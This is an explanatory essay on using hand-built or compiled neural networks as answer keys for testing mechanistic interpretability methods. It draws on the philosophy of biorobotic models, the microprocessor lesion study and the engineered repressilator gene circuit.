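# Building mechanisms by hand as a test of interpretability claims

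## Why interpretability lacks an answer key, and what building can supply

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. Developers design the process that trains a network, but not the resulting computation, which they almost never understand, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Researchers therefore take the network apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. The testing is the weak point because an ordinarily trained network has no answer key, meaning a known correct description of its computation to check the proposals against.

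One response is to build networks with a mechanism or behaviour that researchers chose. They can write a network's weights by hand, compile a program into a network, train a network until it contains a chosen mechanism, or train a chosen behaviour into a language model. This provides ground truth, meaning facts about the network that are true because its makers put them there. It is harder to tell how much those facts reveal about a network that nobody designed.

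### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed, and its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. Anyone who has the network can read all of these numbers but doesn't know what they mean.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of a running total at the token's position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so a late layer can use what a much earlier one added. Attention layers alternate with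 MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and their basic function is to move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer works on each position separately. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed a vocabulary for what happens between a network's input and its output. In this vocabulary, a feature is something about the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A single neuron often responds to more than one feature. For example, *Zoom In* shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

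A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, the first minus the second. The number is 1 if only the first is on and −1 if only the second is on, so a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately can recover both features. But when both are on, they cancel and both look absent. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, so a network with too few dimensions gains a lot from sharing and loses little. Sharing does make the network harder to interpret, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect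 in small trained networks, but warns that it is very unclear what to generalise to real ones.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a task. The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attributed this to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Such work assumes, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out, that activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine them in circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms people can follow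 at some level.

### Testing a proposed circuit

A made-up network with two components is enough to show how the tests work. Its input x is 1 for French text and 0 for English, and its output is a score for a French next word. The residual stream carries x and the score so far, which starts at 0.

- Component A reads x and adds 3x to the score.
- Component B comes later. It reads x and the score so far, and adds whatever the score still lacks to reach 4x.

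On French text A adds 3, B adds 1, and the output is 4. On English text both add 0.

Ablation means overwriting a component's activation to remove its contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0. If we set A to 0 on French text, B reads a score of 0 and adds 4, so the output is still 4. If we set B to 0 instead, the output is 3. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the component's average over a set of inputs. A's average over equal amounts of French and English is 1.5, so B adds 2.5 and the output is again 4.

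An interchange intervention runs the network on one input while giving a component the activation it would have on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the method, including activation patching and resample ablation. Its advantage is precision. If a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in", the landmark changes but the language and grammar stay the same. In the invented network, giving A its English value during a French run does not change the output, because B compensates. Giving B its English value lowers the output from 4 to 3.

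Faithfulness applies such replacements to everything outside a proposed circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures the behaviour, C is the network with only the circuit intact, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the whole network. Let m be the score on French text, with zero ablation. The whole network gives 4 and the fully ablated one gives 0. The circuit consisting of A alone gets 3/4, or 0.75. The circuit consisting of B alone gets 4/4, or 1.

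So B alone is a perfect circuit by this measure, although A supplies three of the four points in an ordinary run. Real networks do something similar. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers in GPT-2 small, heads that take over the copying only when an experimenter knocks out the regular ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

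### Nobody has marked the tests

The mistake about B is easy to see because we can read the rules for A and B, which we can't do for a trained network. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that validating a checking procedure would require showing that it tells true circuits from false ones, and nobody knows the true circuits of the networks that matter. Researchers therefore judge circuits by measurements they have no way to validate.

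The lack of an answer key is a practical problem because measurements of the same circuit disagree. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same ablation method. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which had scored 87% for faithfulness in the original test. Other reasonable choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads, or substituting values from another prompt instead of averages, gave the same circuit some scores above 100% and others below 0%. Even for a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, they found that which connections belong to the "true" circuit depends on the type of ablation.

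Faithfulness scores can also rank circuits in the wrong order. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of circuits of equal size and counted how often each gave the same answer as the intact model on fresh prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four automated search methods had proposed the circuits, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the model less often. The researchers' explanation is that ablating the surroundings changes the inputs of the remaining parts, which then compute something they don't ordinarily compute, as happens to B in the invented network. When they restored selected original signals, 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed.

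The standard for the better circuit also comes from runs with the rest of the network ablated, so the pairs alone are stronger evidence that the two measurements conflict than of which one is right. The comparison is more informative in the networks whose mechanism was known in advance, where some candidates also score higher on faithfulness than the known mechanism while reproducing much less of the behaviour.

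Interchange interventions can also mislead, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a numerical example. Suppose a layer has three activations, (2, 0, 1) on one input and (0, 0, 0) on another, and the output is the sum of the second and third. The outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third activation. If we transfer only the component of the first input's activations along the direction in which the first two activations increase equally, the second input's activations become (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1. The intervention reproduces the first input's output exactly, but it does so by changing the first activation, which does not affect the output, and the second, which was 0 on both inputs.

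A circuit can also score highly while missing part of the model's behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that the hand-found circuits it tested, and those from most automated methods, tend to reproduce a model's correct answers but not its errors, even though the same network computes both.

A network with random weights provides a very limited answer key. It has learned nothing, so any task mechanism that a method finds in it is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, collects cases in which standard methods, including circuit discovery, produce plausible explanations for random networks. Testing on random networks can expose a method that finds mechanisms where none exist, but not one that finds the wrong mechanism in a network that has one.

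### Three claims a construction might support

A built network, meaning any network that people have made to contain a mechanism or behaviour of their choosing, can supply a fuller key. If its makers know the circuit, they can do what Mueller and colleagues recommend and drop faithfulness in favour of precision and recall: the share of the reported connections that belong to the circuit, and the share of the circuit's connections that the method reported. But people build networks in support of quite different claims:

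- This mechanism can produce the behaviour.
- This method recovers a mechanism that is there.
- This trained network uses this mechanism.

Philosophers of science would call an account that supports only the first claim a how-possibly explanation, and an account that establishes the last claim a how-actually explanation.

The invented network shows how much these differ. Suppose ordinary training produced it and nobody has seen its rules. A researcher suspects that B alone produces the score, so she builds a network containing only B to test whether it could. On French text, B reads an empty score and adds 4. On English text, it adds 0. This is the right behaviour, so B alone can produce it.

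Next she wants a method for finding the responsible component. Her rule is to pick the single component whose faithfulness is closest to 1. To test it, she builds a second network with the same B and a dummy A that always adds 0. A gets a faithfulness of 0 and B gets 1, so the rule correctly identifies B as the mechanism.

She then applies the rule to the trained network. It picks B again, with a perfect score, but this time it is wrong because A contributes most to the output. Both constructions were sound, and B has identical weights in all three networks. The rule fails here because the trained network has a component that compensates for another. The practice network had no such component, and to include one she would have had to suspect it beforehand. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about tests on artificial data with known features. They argue that success shows only that a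 method recovers features from the generator the experimenters chose, and that extending the result to a trained network requires checking properties of that network that nobody knows.

Evidence for the claim about the trained network has to come partly from that network. Here, one more experiment would be enough. If B produced the whole score, ablating B would reduce the output to 0, but the output only falls to 3. A real network such as GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore about 2 × 10^43 different combinations of heads to ablate, so researchers have to pick a few and hope they include the informative ones. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that seeing the behaviour change after ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the mechanism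 is located there and nowhere else.

### Four kinds of built network

Built networks differ in how much their makers pin down. With hand-set weights, a person writes down every number. A compiled transformer gets its weights from a compiler that translates a human-readable program; Tracr is the best-known such compiler. For a planted circuit, the makers specify the mechanism and let training find weights that realise it, an approach that *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced by using interchange interventions during training. A model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to show a chosen behaviour. (Sharkey and colleagues use that phrase differently, for a standard network that many groups study in common, as biologists do with the fruit fly.)

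| Kind | What the maker specifies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | Every weight | Whether a trained network with the same behaviour computes it the same way |
| Compiled transformer | A program, from which the compiler generates the weights | Whether methods that succeed on such tidy weights also succeed on learned ones |
| Planted circuit | The circuit, and which components should carry it | How the learned weights realise it, and whether other components contribute too |
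| Model organism | The behaviour | The mechanism behind the behaviour |

Further down the table, ordinary training determines more of the network. The networks are more like the ones people want to understand, but the answer key contains less. For a model organism, it contains only the behaviour, which is enough to test a tool that is supposed to reveal hidden behaviour but not to test a proposed circuit.

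## What philosophers say about learning from built models

Scientists built machines to test explanations of how animals and brains produce behaviour long before anyone needed to explain a neural network. The results were hard to interpret because a machine can do what an animal does without doing it the same way. Philosophers of science have studied when such a machine supports an explanation of the animal, and much of what they found also applies to hand-built networks.

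### The synthetic method

The synthetic method is to study a system by building an artefact that embodies a hypothesis about it and seeing how the artefact behaves. The system that the builder wants to learn about is the target. Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, goes through the steps with human hearing as the example:

1. The builder states a hypothesis about the target. Here the target is the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. The hypothesis is that the physical properties of a membrane inside it make cells at different places respond to different frequencies of sound.
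2. She builds something with those properties, such as a computer simulation. Georg von Békésy, who first investigated the question, used rubber.
3. She gives the artefact the same sounds as human listeners and compares the results, counting the artefact's strongest output frequency as the pitch it "hears".
4. She draws a conclusion about the target. If the pitches differ, the hypothesis is not enough to explain how people hear pitch. If they agree, the hypothesis gains some support, but how much depends on what else could have produced the agreement.

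The reason to build a mechanism is that people are bad at working out what it will do. Asaro (2006), in *Working Models and the Synthetic Method*, quotes an example from the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. Suppose that every impulse crossing a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, makes it easier for the next one to cross. This must have large effects on an animal's behaviour, but for fifty years nobody could deduce what they would be once the process had run for a long time. People could observe these effects by building a machine with the same property.

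The difficulty is in the second step, because a hypothesis can leave details open but a working artefact needs every part filled in. Webb writes that a simulation would ideally represent the whole hypothesis and nothing else. In practice, builders add some components and simplifications just to make the simulation run, and these can affect the result.

### From electronic brains to robot animals

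Damiano and Fleres (2026), in *Systemic synthetic modelling*, trace the method to the early twentieth century, drawing on the historian Roberto Cordeschi, as Asaro does. One early machine was an "electric dog", inspired by the biologist Jacques Loeb's theory that simple animals turn mechanically towards stimuli such as light. In the 1930s the engineer Thomas Ross built machines that learned to get through mazes.

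Asaro concentrates on two machines from 1948. Ashby's Homeostat consisted of four connected units, each with a needle that was stable only in the middle of a trough of water. When a needle strayed, its unit switched between electrical resistances from a randomised set until the needle settled. Since every unit affected the others, all four had to settle together. Ashby then used the Homeostat to repeat an experiment in which a surgeon had swapped the muscles in a monkey's arm so that they moved it the wrong way, and the monkey had quickly relearned how to control it. Ashby reversed the current through one unit, and the machine became unstable, searched briefly and stabilised again.

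The other machine was the Tortoise, a three-wheeled robot made by Grey Walter, who studied the brain's electrical activity. It had two motors and two sensors, one for light and one for touch. It explored rooms, went around obstacles and approached lights. It also reacted to its reflection in a mirror because it could detect its own pilot light, which Walter had added only to show when the steering was on.

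According to Asaro, these machines were mainly demonstrations of sufficiency. Many people believed that adaptation and purposeful behaviour required something peculiar to living things, and a machine that adapts refutes that belief. Asaro calls this a fairly weak form of argument, though an important one at the time. Walter did not think that animals contained the Tortoise's circuits, and the argument did not depend on whether a brain has anything like the Homeostat's switch.

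Researchers in biorobotics, who use robots to study animals, ask more specific questions. In one of Webb's examples, people drawing curves slow their hands in tight bends, following a relationship between speed and curvature called the two-thirds power law. Researchers had wondered whether the nervous system contains this law as an explicit rule. Stefan Schaal and Dagmar Sternad programmed a robot arm to move each joint in a simple smooth rhythm, with no such rule, and its movements still followed the law. So the law's presence in human drawing is no evidence that the brain represents it. Similarly, in interpretability, a regular pattern in a network's output doesn't show that the network has a component for that pattern.

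### Seven ways in which a model can resemble its target

In *The Logic of Interactive Biorobotics*, Datteri (2020) discusses a permissive definition of a model by the philosopher Mauricio Suárez. On this definition, a robot is a model of a bat if somebody takes it to represent a bat and can draw inferences about bats from it. Even if all the inferences are false, the robot is still a model, though a bad one. Webb separates seven respects in which models differ, which gives us a way to say what is good or bad about a model.

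| Respect | Question | Example from biorobotics |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the model test a hypothesis about a real target? | A robot built to test whether one motion-sensitive circuit could control several flight behaviours in flies |
| Level | What are its smallest units? | A robot cricket controlled by four simulated neurons |
| Generality | How many kinds of target does it represent? | A copy of the cricket's ear, which gives direction only at the frequency of the cricket's song |
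| Abstraction | How much of the target does it leave out? | A swinging robot ape with two links, and a later one with nine |
| Structural accuracy | Does it work by the same mechanism as the target? | A robot arm whose makers tried to base every specification on physiological data |
| Match | Does it behave like the target? | An electronic chip tested in a flight simulator made for real flies |
| Medium | What is it made of? | A robot moth with antennae from real moths |

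Webb mainly argues that a model that does well in one respect won't necessarily do well in another. Adding detail doesn't make a model more accurate if the details are wrong. A model of single neurons isn't necessarily more accurate than a model of whole brain areas, and leaving things out isn't enough to make a model general.

Some of these mistakes are easy to make with built networks. A transformer with hand-set weights has the same medium as a trained transformer and the same units at the same level, a closer match than any robot has to the animal it models. The built transformer can also match the trained network's output exactly. But interpretability researchers care about structural accuracy, which is a separate question. A built network might have all the right kinds of parts and still combine them differently from the trained network.

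### When a robot's failure counts against the hypothesis

A mismatch between artefact and target doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis, because the prediction came from the hypothesis together with everything the builder added, and any of the additions might be at fault. Datteri and Tamburrini (2007), in *Biorobotic Experiments for the Discovery of Biological Mechanisms*, list what experimenters have to do before they can count a result for or against the hypothesis. They have to translate the description of a biological mechanism into a description of a robotic one, and separate the features that represent something in the animal from implementation details. They also have to calibrate the robot in preliminary experiments and watch the test environment for disturbances.

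Lobsters find the source of a smell in turbulent water, and one hypothesis was that they compare the concentrations at their two antennules (small antennae) at each moment and turn accordingly. Frank Grasso and colleagues built a robot that did this and tested it in the tank they used for real lobsters, but it did not perform as lobsters do.

The robot's failure could have been due to the hypothesis or to something about the robot itself. The hypothesis didn't specify how far apart the sensors should be, so the builders had to choose a spacing. If the robot had failed at only one spacing, that choice might have been the cause. They tried several spacings and it made no difference. This showed experimentally that the spacing was an implementation detail, which made the failure much better evidence against the hypothesis. If the robot had had a weak battery or miscalibrated sensors, the same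 poor performance would have been very weak evidence.

Disturbances can affect a robot through parts that nobody intended to test. When researchers took a robot cricket outdoors to see whether it could find the source of a song, the grass slowed it down in a way that it does not slow real crickets. A failure caused by the grass would not have been evidence for or against the hypothesis about hearing. But the builders did learn that real crickets may use feedback to correct their course when grass pushes them aside, since the robot had no such feedback.

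The same reasoning applies when an interpretability method fails on a built network. The network has the mechanism its makers intended, but it also has incidental properties, such as the size of its weights or the directions in which it stores variables. If the method fails because of those properties, the failure is little evidence of whether it can find that mechanism elsewhere. Researchers could learn whether the mechanism or an incidental property is responsible by changing the incidental properties while keeping the mechanism fixed, as the lobster's builders did with the sensors.

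### Robots that replace an animal and robots that meet one

In the experiments described so far, the robot stood in for the animal. In a more recent kind of experiment, the robot interacts with the animal itself. Datteri argues that this is not the synthetic method, even though both involve building robots to learn about animals, because the robot stimulates the animal rather than simulating it.

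A robot bat is an example of simulation. Bats steer by echoes, and in cluttered places too many echoes overlap for them to locate every object. Bou Mansour and colleagues proposed that a bat compares the loudness at its two ears and moves its head as it does so. They tested two versions on a robot, one with a fixed head and one that turned its head to either side depending on the difference in loudness. The fixed head led to fewer collisions. They concluded that head movements are a disadvantage for a bat that can't work out the layout of its surroundings. They didn't test real bats, so the conclusion depends on the robot being like a bat in the ways that matter. Webb warns that finding out which strategy works best on a possibly inaccurate robot doesn't necessarily tell us what the animal does.

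In one stimulation study, Butler and Fernández-Juricic covered a robot in the skin of a dead starling and placed it near a live one. When the robot directed its gaze at an empty compartment, the live bird was more likely to look there too. They concluded that starlings recognise where other starlings are attending. Because they measured the behaviour of a real starling, they didn't have to assume that the robot thinks like one, but they did have to assume that the live bird reacted to the robot as it would to another bird. Datteri calls a study "distal" if it makes this further inference from robots to animals, and "proximal" if it only draws conclusions about how animals react to robots. In *The methods of biorobotics*, Datteri adds that distal studies therefore have to justify the resemblance between robot and animal, which proximal studies don't need.

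Datteri does not discuss neural networks, but his contrast helps to separate two uses of hand-built mechanisms. A free-standing reconstruction performs the trained network's task, and researchers compare its behaviour with the original's, as with the robot bat. A substitution test replaces part of a trained network with a built part and measures whether the whole still works. Most of the target is present, as with the starlings, and the trained components respond to the built part's output.

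The robot starling is only a partial parallel, because it replaced a neighbour of the bird under study rather than a piece of its brain. A hybrid of animal and machine is a closer case. Datteri (2009), in *Simulation experiments in bionics*, analyses experiments on how lampreys (eel-like fish) stabilise their bodies, and distinguishes replacing a biological component with an artificial one from replacing an artificial component with a biological one. In a substitution test, the built part also simulates the part it replaced and stimulates the rest of the network. The researcher therefore has to justify both that it resembles the original part and that the rest of the network responds to it normally.

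In the invented network, B makes up whatever A leaves missing from the score. Suppose a researcher notices that B adds 1 on French text and 0 on English, and concludes that B adds 1 whenever the text is French. She replaces B with a part that does this. The output is still correct, 4 for French and 0 for English, but her account of B is wrong. She would find out if she also ablated A. On French text, the original B would then add 4 and keep the output at 4, while her replacement would still add 1, so the output would fall to 1.

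Replacing A is even less informative, since B would compensate for a dummy that adds nothing. So a successful substitution shows that the rest of the trained network can produce the right output with the built part in place, which a free-standing reconstruction cannot show. But it does not show that the built part computes what the original did, or even that it does anything.

### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

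Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, described the general form of this problem in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006). A how-possibly model describes parts that could be organised to produce a behaviour. The modeller may not know whether the target has those parts, or whether they could do what the model requires. A how-actually model describes the real parts, activities and organisation that produce the behaviour in the target. Craver places how-plausibly models between the two. These fit what is known about the target's parts to varying degrees.

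Craver's main example is a set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a nerve fibre. The equations reproduce the impulse very well. Their form suggests that charged particles move within the cell membrane and let ions through when enough of the particles are in position. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the good fit was no evidence for this mechanism. Other equations could have fitted about as well, so researchers had to study the membrane itself to find out how ions get through.

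Matching behaviour alone gives only a how-possibly explanation. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and then we can't tell from the behaviour which one is at work. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Webb describes a robot that reproduced how desert ants use landmarks to find their way back to a place. One version stored a whole panoramic view of the landmarks around the place and compared it with what it saw. Another stored only a single average direction vector. Both versions reproduced the homing behaviour, so an ant could be using either method.

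Some philosophers conclude that no comparison of behaviour can ever support a claim about internal mechanisms. Webb thinks this goes too far. A match supports the hypothesis to the extent that it would be a surprising coincidence otherwise. Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

odds of H after the match = odds of H before × P(match | H) / P(match | not H)

Here H is the hypothesis that the target uses the built mechanism. Suppose a match is certain if H is true. If there is an 80% chance of a match even when H is false, observing one multiplies the odds of H by only 1.25. If that chance is 5%, it multiplies them by 20. So the strength of the evidence depends mainly on how likely rival mechanisms are to produce a match, which a builder who has tried only one mechanism doesn't know.

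So some matches between a model and its target are much stronger evidence than others. The robot arm that drew curves followed the power law for small patterns but deviated from it for large ones, and so did people. A mechanism that contained the law as an explicit rule could easily reproduce the law, but would need something extra to deviate from it for large patterns. A neural network's errors are informative in the same way, which is one reason to worry about the finding in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that proposed circuits tend to reproduce a model's correct answers but not its mistakes.

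Webb also mentions two ways builders can fool themselves about a match. They can adjust a model's parameters until it fits, which can hide substantial errors in the model, or they can adjust how they interpret its output. Both make a match more likely when the hypothesis is false, so the match is weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

A better way to get from how-possibly towards how-actually is to look inside the target for something the model requires. Neil Burgess and colleagues built a robot that navigated using a model of the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places. The model required cells that respond to a wall at a particular distance and direction. Nobody had yet found such cells in rats, but the researchers predicted that they would be in or upstream of the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. In 2009 Colin Lever and colleagues reported cells of this kind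 in the subiculum, another neighbouring region. The predicted location was only roughly right, but the finding is evidence about the rat's actual mechanism, which the robot's navigation, however good, could not have provided.

Interpretability researchers are better placed than biologists to check whether a built model works the same way as its target, because they can read and change every activation in the target. So they have less excuse for checking only that the two behave alike.

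### How much do makers know?

The case for using built networks as an answer key rests on the old idea that we know best what we have made. Dumouchel (2021), in *Synthetic epistemology and ontology*, finds versions of it in Hobbes, Locke, Vico and Marx. Hobbes and Locke thought that geometry and political philosophy could be more certain than physics. We choose the premises of geometry, so we can be sure of what follows from them, but in physics we have to guess at causes we did not create, so our conclusions are uncertain too.

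This is a good argument for ground truth. A person who writes down a network's weights to implement a certain algorithm doesn't have to infer the algorithm from experiments. But her certainty covers only what follows from her own choices, and nobody chooses a trained network's weights in that sense, because they come from training. She could know the design of her own network perfectly and still know nothing about how another network does the same task. Biologists have a similar problem when they apply a result from mice to people, although mice and people at least share ancestors.

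Another, less obvious objection is that makers often don't know their own artefacts very well. After the Homeostat, Ashby built a much more complicated machine called DAMS, the Dispersive and Multistable System. Although he had designed it, he couldn't make sense of its patterns of behaviour. Asaro reports that Ashby gave up after nearly seven years and largely left it out of his publications. Walter knew every circuit in the Tortoise but did not foresee what it would do in front of a mirror. Biologists who engineered the repressilator, a gene circuit designed to oscillate, were surprised too. Similarly, knowing the program of the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues examined did not settle which connections made up its circuit.

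For Dumouchel, artificial models are valuable because they can reveal things their makers did not put in, a kind of "disciplined serendipity". He rejects the view that building merely applies knowledge we already have, and so can check a theory but never discover anything. His counterexample is Wilhelm Röntgen, who found that a device built for investigating cathode rays also produced X-rays.

This is a good defence of building as a way to discover things, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the design as an answer key. The more an artefact can surprise its makers, the less they can assume that their design describes it completely. If an interpretability method reports a component that isn't in the design, it may be wrong, or it may have found something the makers missed. The design can't show which, so somebody has to check the network.

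### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording published *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, the best-known attempt to test methods of analysis on an artefact that engineers already understand completely. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated the chip transistor by transistor while it ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as its "behaviours". Unlike neuroscientists, they could record everything in the system without noise.

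They began with lesions, the equivalent of ablation in a neural network, removing each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checking whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game happened to need at start-up and the others did not. It would therefore be wrong to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as the usual logic of lesion studies might suggest.

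Other methods did little better. Some transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as neurons in the visual system are tuned to features of an image, but they had no direct role in determining it. Average activity over regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings. A method that reduces the whole recording to a few components did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of these methods recovered the chip's organisation, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form adders and registers (small stores for numbers). Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists might not come to understand the brain with current methods, however much data they collect.

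An obvious objection to judging the methods by this result is that a chip isn't a brain. A processor is general-purpose hardware, and it plays Donkey Kong rather than Pitfall because of a program stored in memory outside the chip, so the game can't be found in the transistors. As far as anyone knows, brains have no such clean division between hardware and program, and a lesion in the visual cortex impairs vision in particular. A method that relies on functions having their own locations could therefore fail on a chip and still work reasonably well on a brain.

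This reply has some force, but it requires defenders of lesion studies to say which property of brains makes the method work and to give evidence that brains have it. Before the experiment, they could easily leave that assumption unstated. The failure refutes the claim that lesions reveal what a component is for in every system, but leaves open the narrower claim that they do so in systems with localised functions.

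The analyses of the chip gave tuning curves, rhythms and selective lesion effects that would have looked quite normal in a paper about a brain, even though the interpretation was wrong. Normal-looking results are therefore not good evidence that an interpretation is right, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how similar chips and brains are. Interpretability researchers face much the same problem when they find a head whose ablation disrupts just one task.

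Built transformers have one advantage over the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied. They can have the same architecture as the trained model, so if a method fails on them, the reply that the artefact is the wrong kind of thing is weaker. Someone can still blame another difference, such as unusually tidy weights, but researchers can test that explanation by building two networks with the same mechanism, one with tidy weights and one without, and seeing whether the method fails on both.

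## Engineered gene circuits that worked for reasons their makers had not foreseen

Engineers chose every transistor in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording analysed. Biologists who build with genes have less control, because they put their designs into living cells full of molecules that nobody designed. Since 2000 they have built small gene circuits, sets of genes that switch one another on and off, partly to learn how natural ones work. Sprinzak and Elowitz (2005) argue in *Reconstruction of genetic circuits* that building a circuit lets researchers test whether it is sufficient for a function, study it without damaging the cell's own functions, and compare different designs for the same job.

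Knuuttila and Loettgers (2013), in *Synthetic Modeling and Mechanistic Account*, examine two of these circuits, both oscillators. Each oscillated, as its makers intended, but also did something that the equations behind it had not predicted.

### The repressilator

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA (mRNA), a short-lived molecule, and making protein from the copy. Proteins called repressors can stop the copying by binding to a gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA where copying starts. In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built a circuit of three repressor genes in which the protein LacI represses the gene for TetR, TetR represses the gene for CI, and CI represses the gene for LacI.

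When LacI is plentiful, TetR becomes scarce, CI builds up, and CI then shuts off LacI. Each protein therefore represses itself after a delay, and its level can rise and fall indefinitely. If only two genes repress each other, each protein instead indirectly supports itself, and the pair can settle with one gene on and the other off. Gardner and colleagues built this two-gene circuit, the "toggle switch", in the same year as the three-gene one, according to *Build to understand* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016).

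Elowitz and Leibler wanted to know how cells could keep time, as they do in the circadian clock that follows day and night. Biologists had modelled these clocks as feedback loops since the 1960s, but according to *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling* (2021), nobody had directly confirmed that such loops could work in a cell until researchers built them.

The design began with two equations for each gene:

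dm/dt = −m + α/(1 + qⁿ) + α₀

dp/dt = −β(p − m)

Here m is the amount of the gene's mRNA, p the amount of its protein, and q the amount of the protein that represses the gene. In the first equation, mRNA decays while the cell makes more, and production slows as the repressor accumulates. The promoter's strength is α, its leak under full repression is α₀, and n describes how sharply repression sets in. In the second equation, the protein level follows the mRNA level, and β is the protein's decay rate divided by the mRNA's.

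The equations have one steady state, in which nothing changes. The circuit oscillates if that state is unstable, so that small disturbances grow. With no leak and n = 2, this happens when

(β + 1)²/β < 3p⁴/(1 + p²),

where p is now the steady protein level, which satisfies p(1 + p²) = α. The left side is smallest at β = 1, when protein and mRNA decay equally fast. In the bacterium *E. coli*, mRNA has a half-life of about 2 minutes. If a repressor's half-life is 60 minutes, β is 1/30 and α has to exceed about 43. If the half-life is 4 minutes, β is 1/2 and an α of about 4.7 is enough. Elowitz and Leibler therefore gave each repressor a tag that made the cell's own enzymes destroy it quickly. They also chose strong promoters with little leak.

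They put the ring into *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA. A second plasmid carried a reporter, a gene for a green fluorescent protein. TetR also represses this gene, so the cells glowed when TetR was scarce. The cells blinked every two and a half hours or slightly longer. The equations had given perfectly regular oscillations, but only about 40% of the cells visibly oscillated, and the timing and brightness varied both between cells and within a single cell.

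Elowitz and Leibler went back to modelling to find out why the oscillations were irregular. Their equations treated the amounts of protein and mRNA as smooth quantities, but a cell may contain only a few molecules of each kind, which react at random moments. When they simulated individual random reactions, the simulated oscillations became irregular in much the same way as those in the cells. According to Knuuttila and Loettgers, this result started a research programme on noise in gene regulation.

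*Biological Control Variously Materialized* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2021) describes how the programme continued. Elowitz and colleagues gave bacteria genes for two fluorescent proteins of different colours, controlled by identical promoters. Anything that affects the whole cell changes both colours together, while a chance event at one gene changes only one, so the researchers could measure the two kinds of noise separately. Elowitz said in an interview that he had no idea beforehand which kind would dominate.

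### What the reporter was doing

The simulation showed that random reactions in the ring could cause the irregularity, but they turned out not to cause all of it. In *Synchronous long-term oscillations in a synthetic gene circuit*, Potvin-Trottier, Lord and colleagues (2016) used a device that let them follow single cells carrying the original repressilator for hundreds of generations. Every cell oscillated, and some of the erratic behaviour that Elowitz and Leibler had reported was due to the limits of their imaging equipment.

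The reporter also contributed to the irregularity of the oscillations. Its plasmid exists in many copies per cell, and theory predicted that their number would fluctuate. When the researchers moved the reporter onto the repressilator's own plasmid, the variation in amplitude fell from 78% to 36% of the mean. The reporter protein also carried a destruction tag, which interfered with the breakdown of the repressors. Without this interference, the oscillations became very regular and their period rose from about 2.4 cell generations to 5.7.

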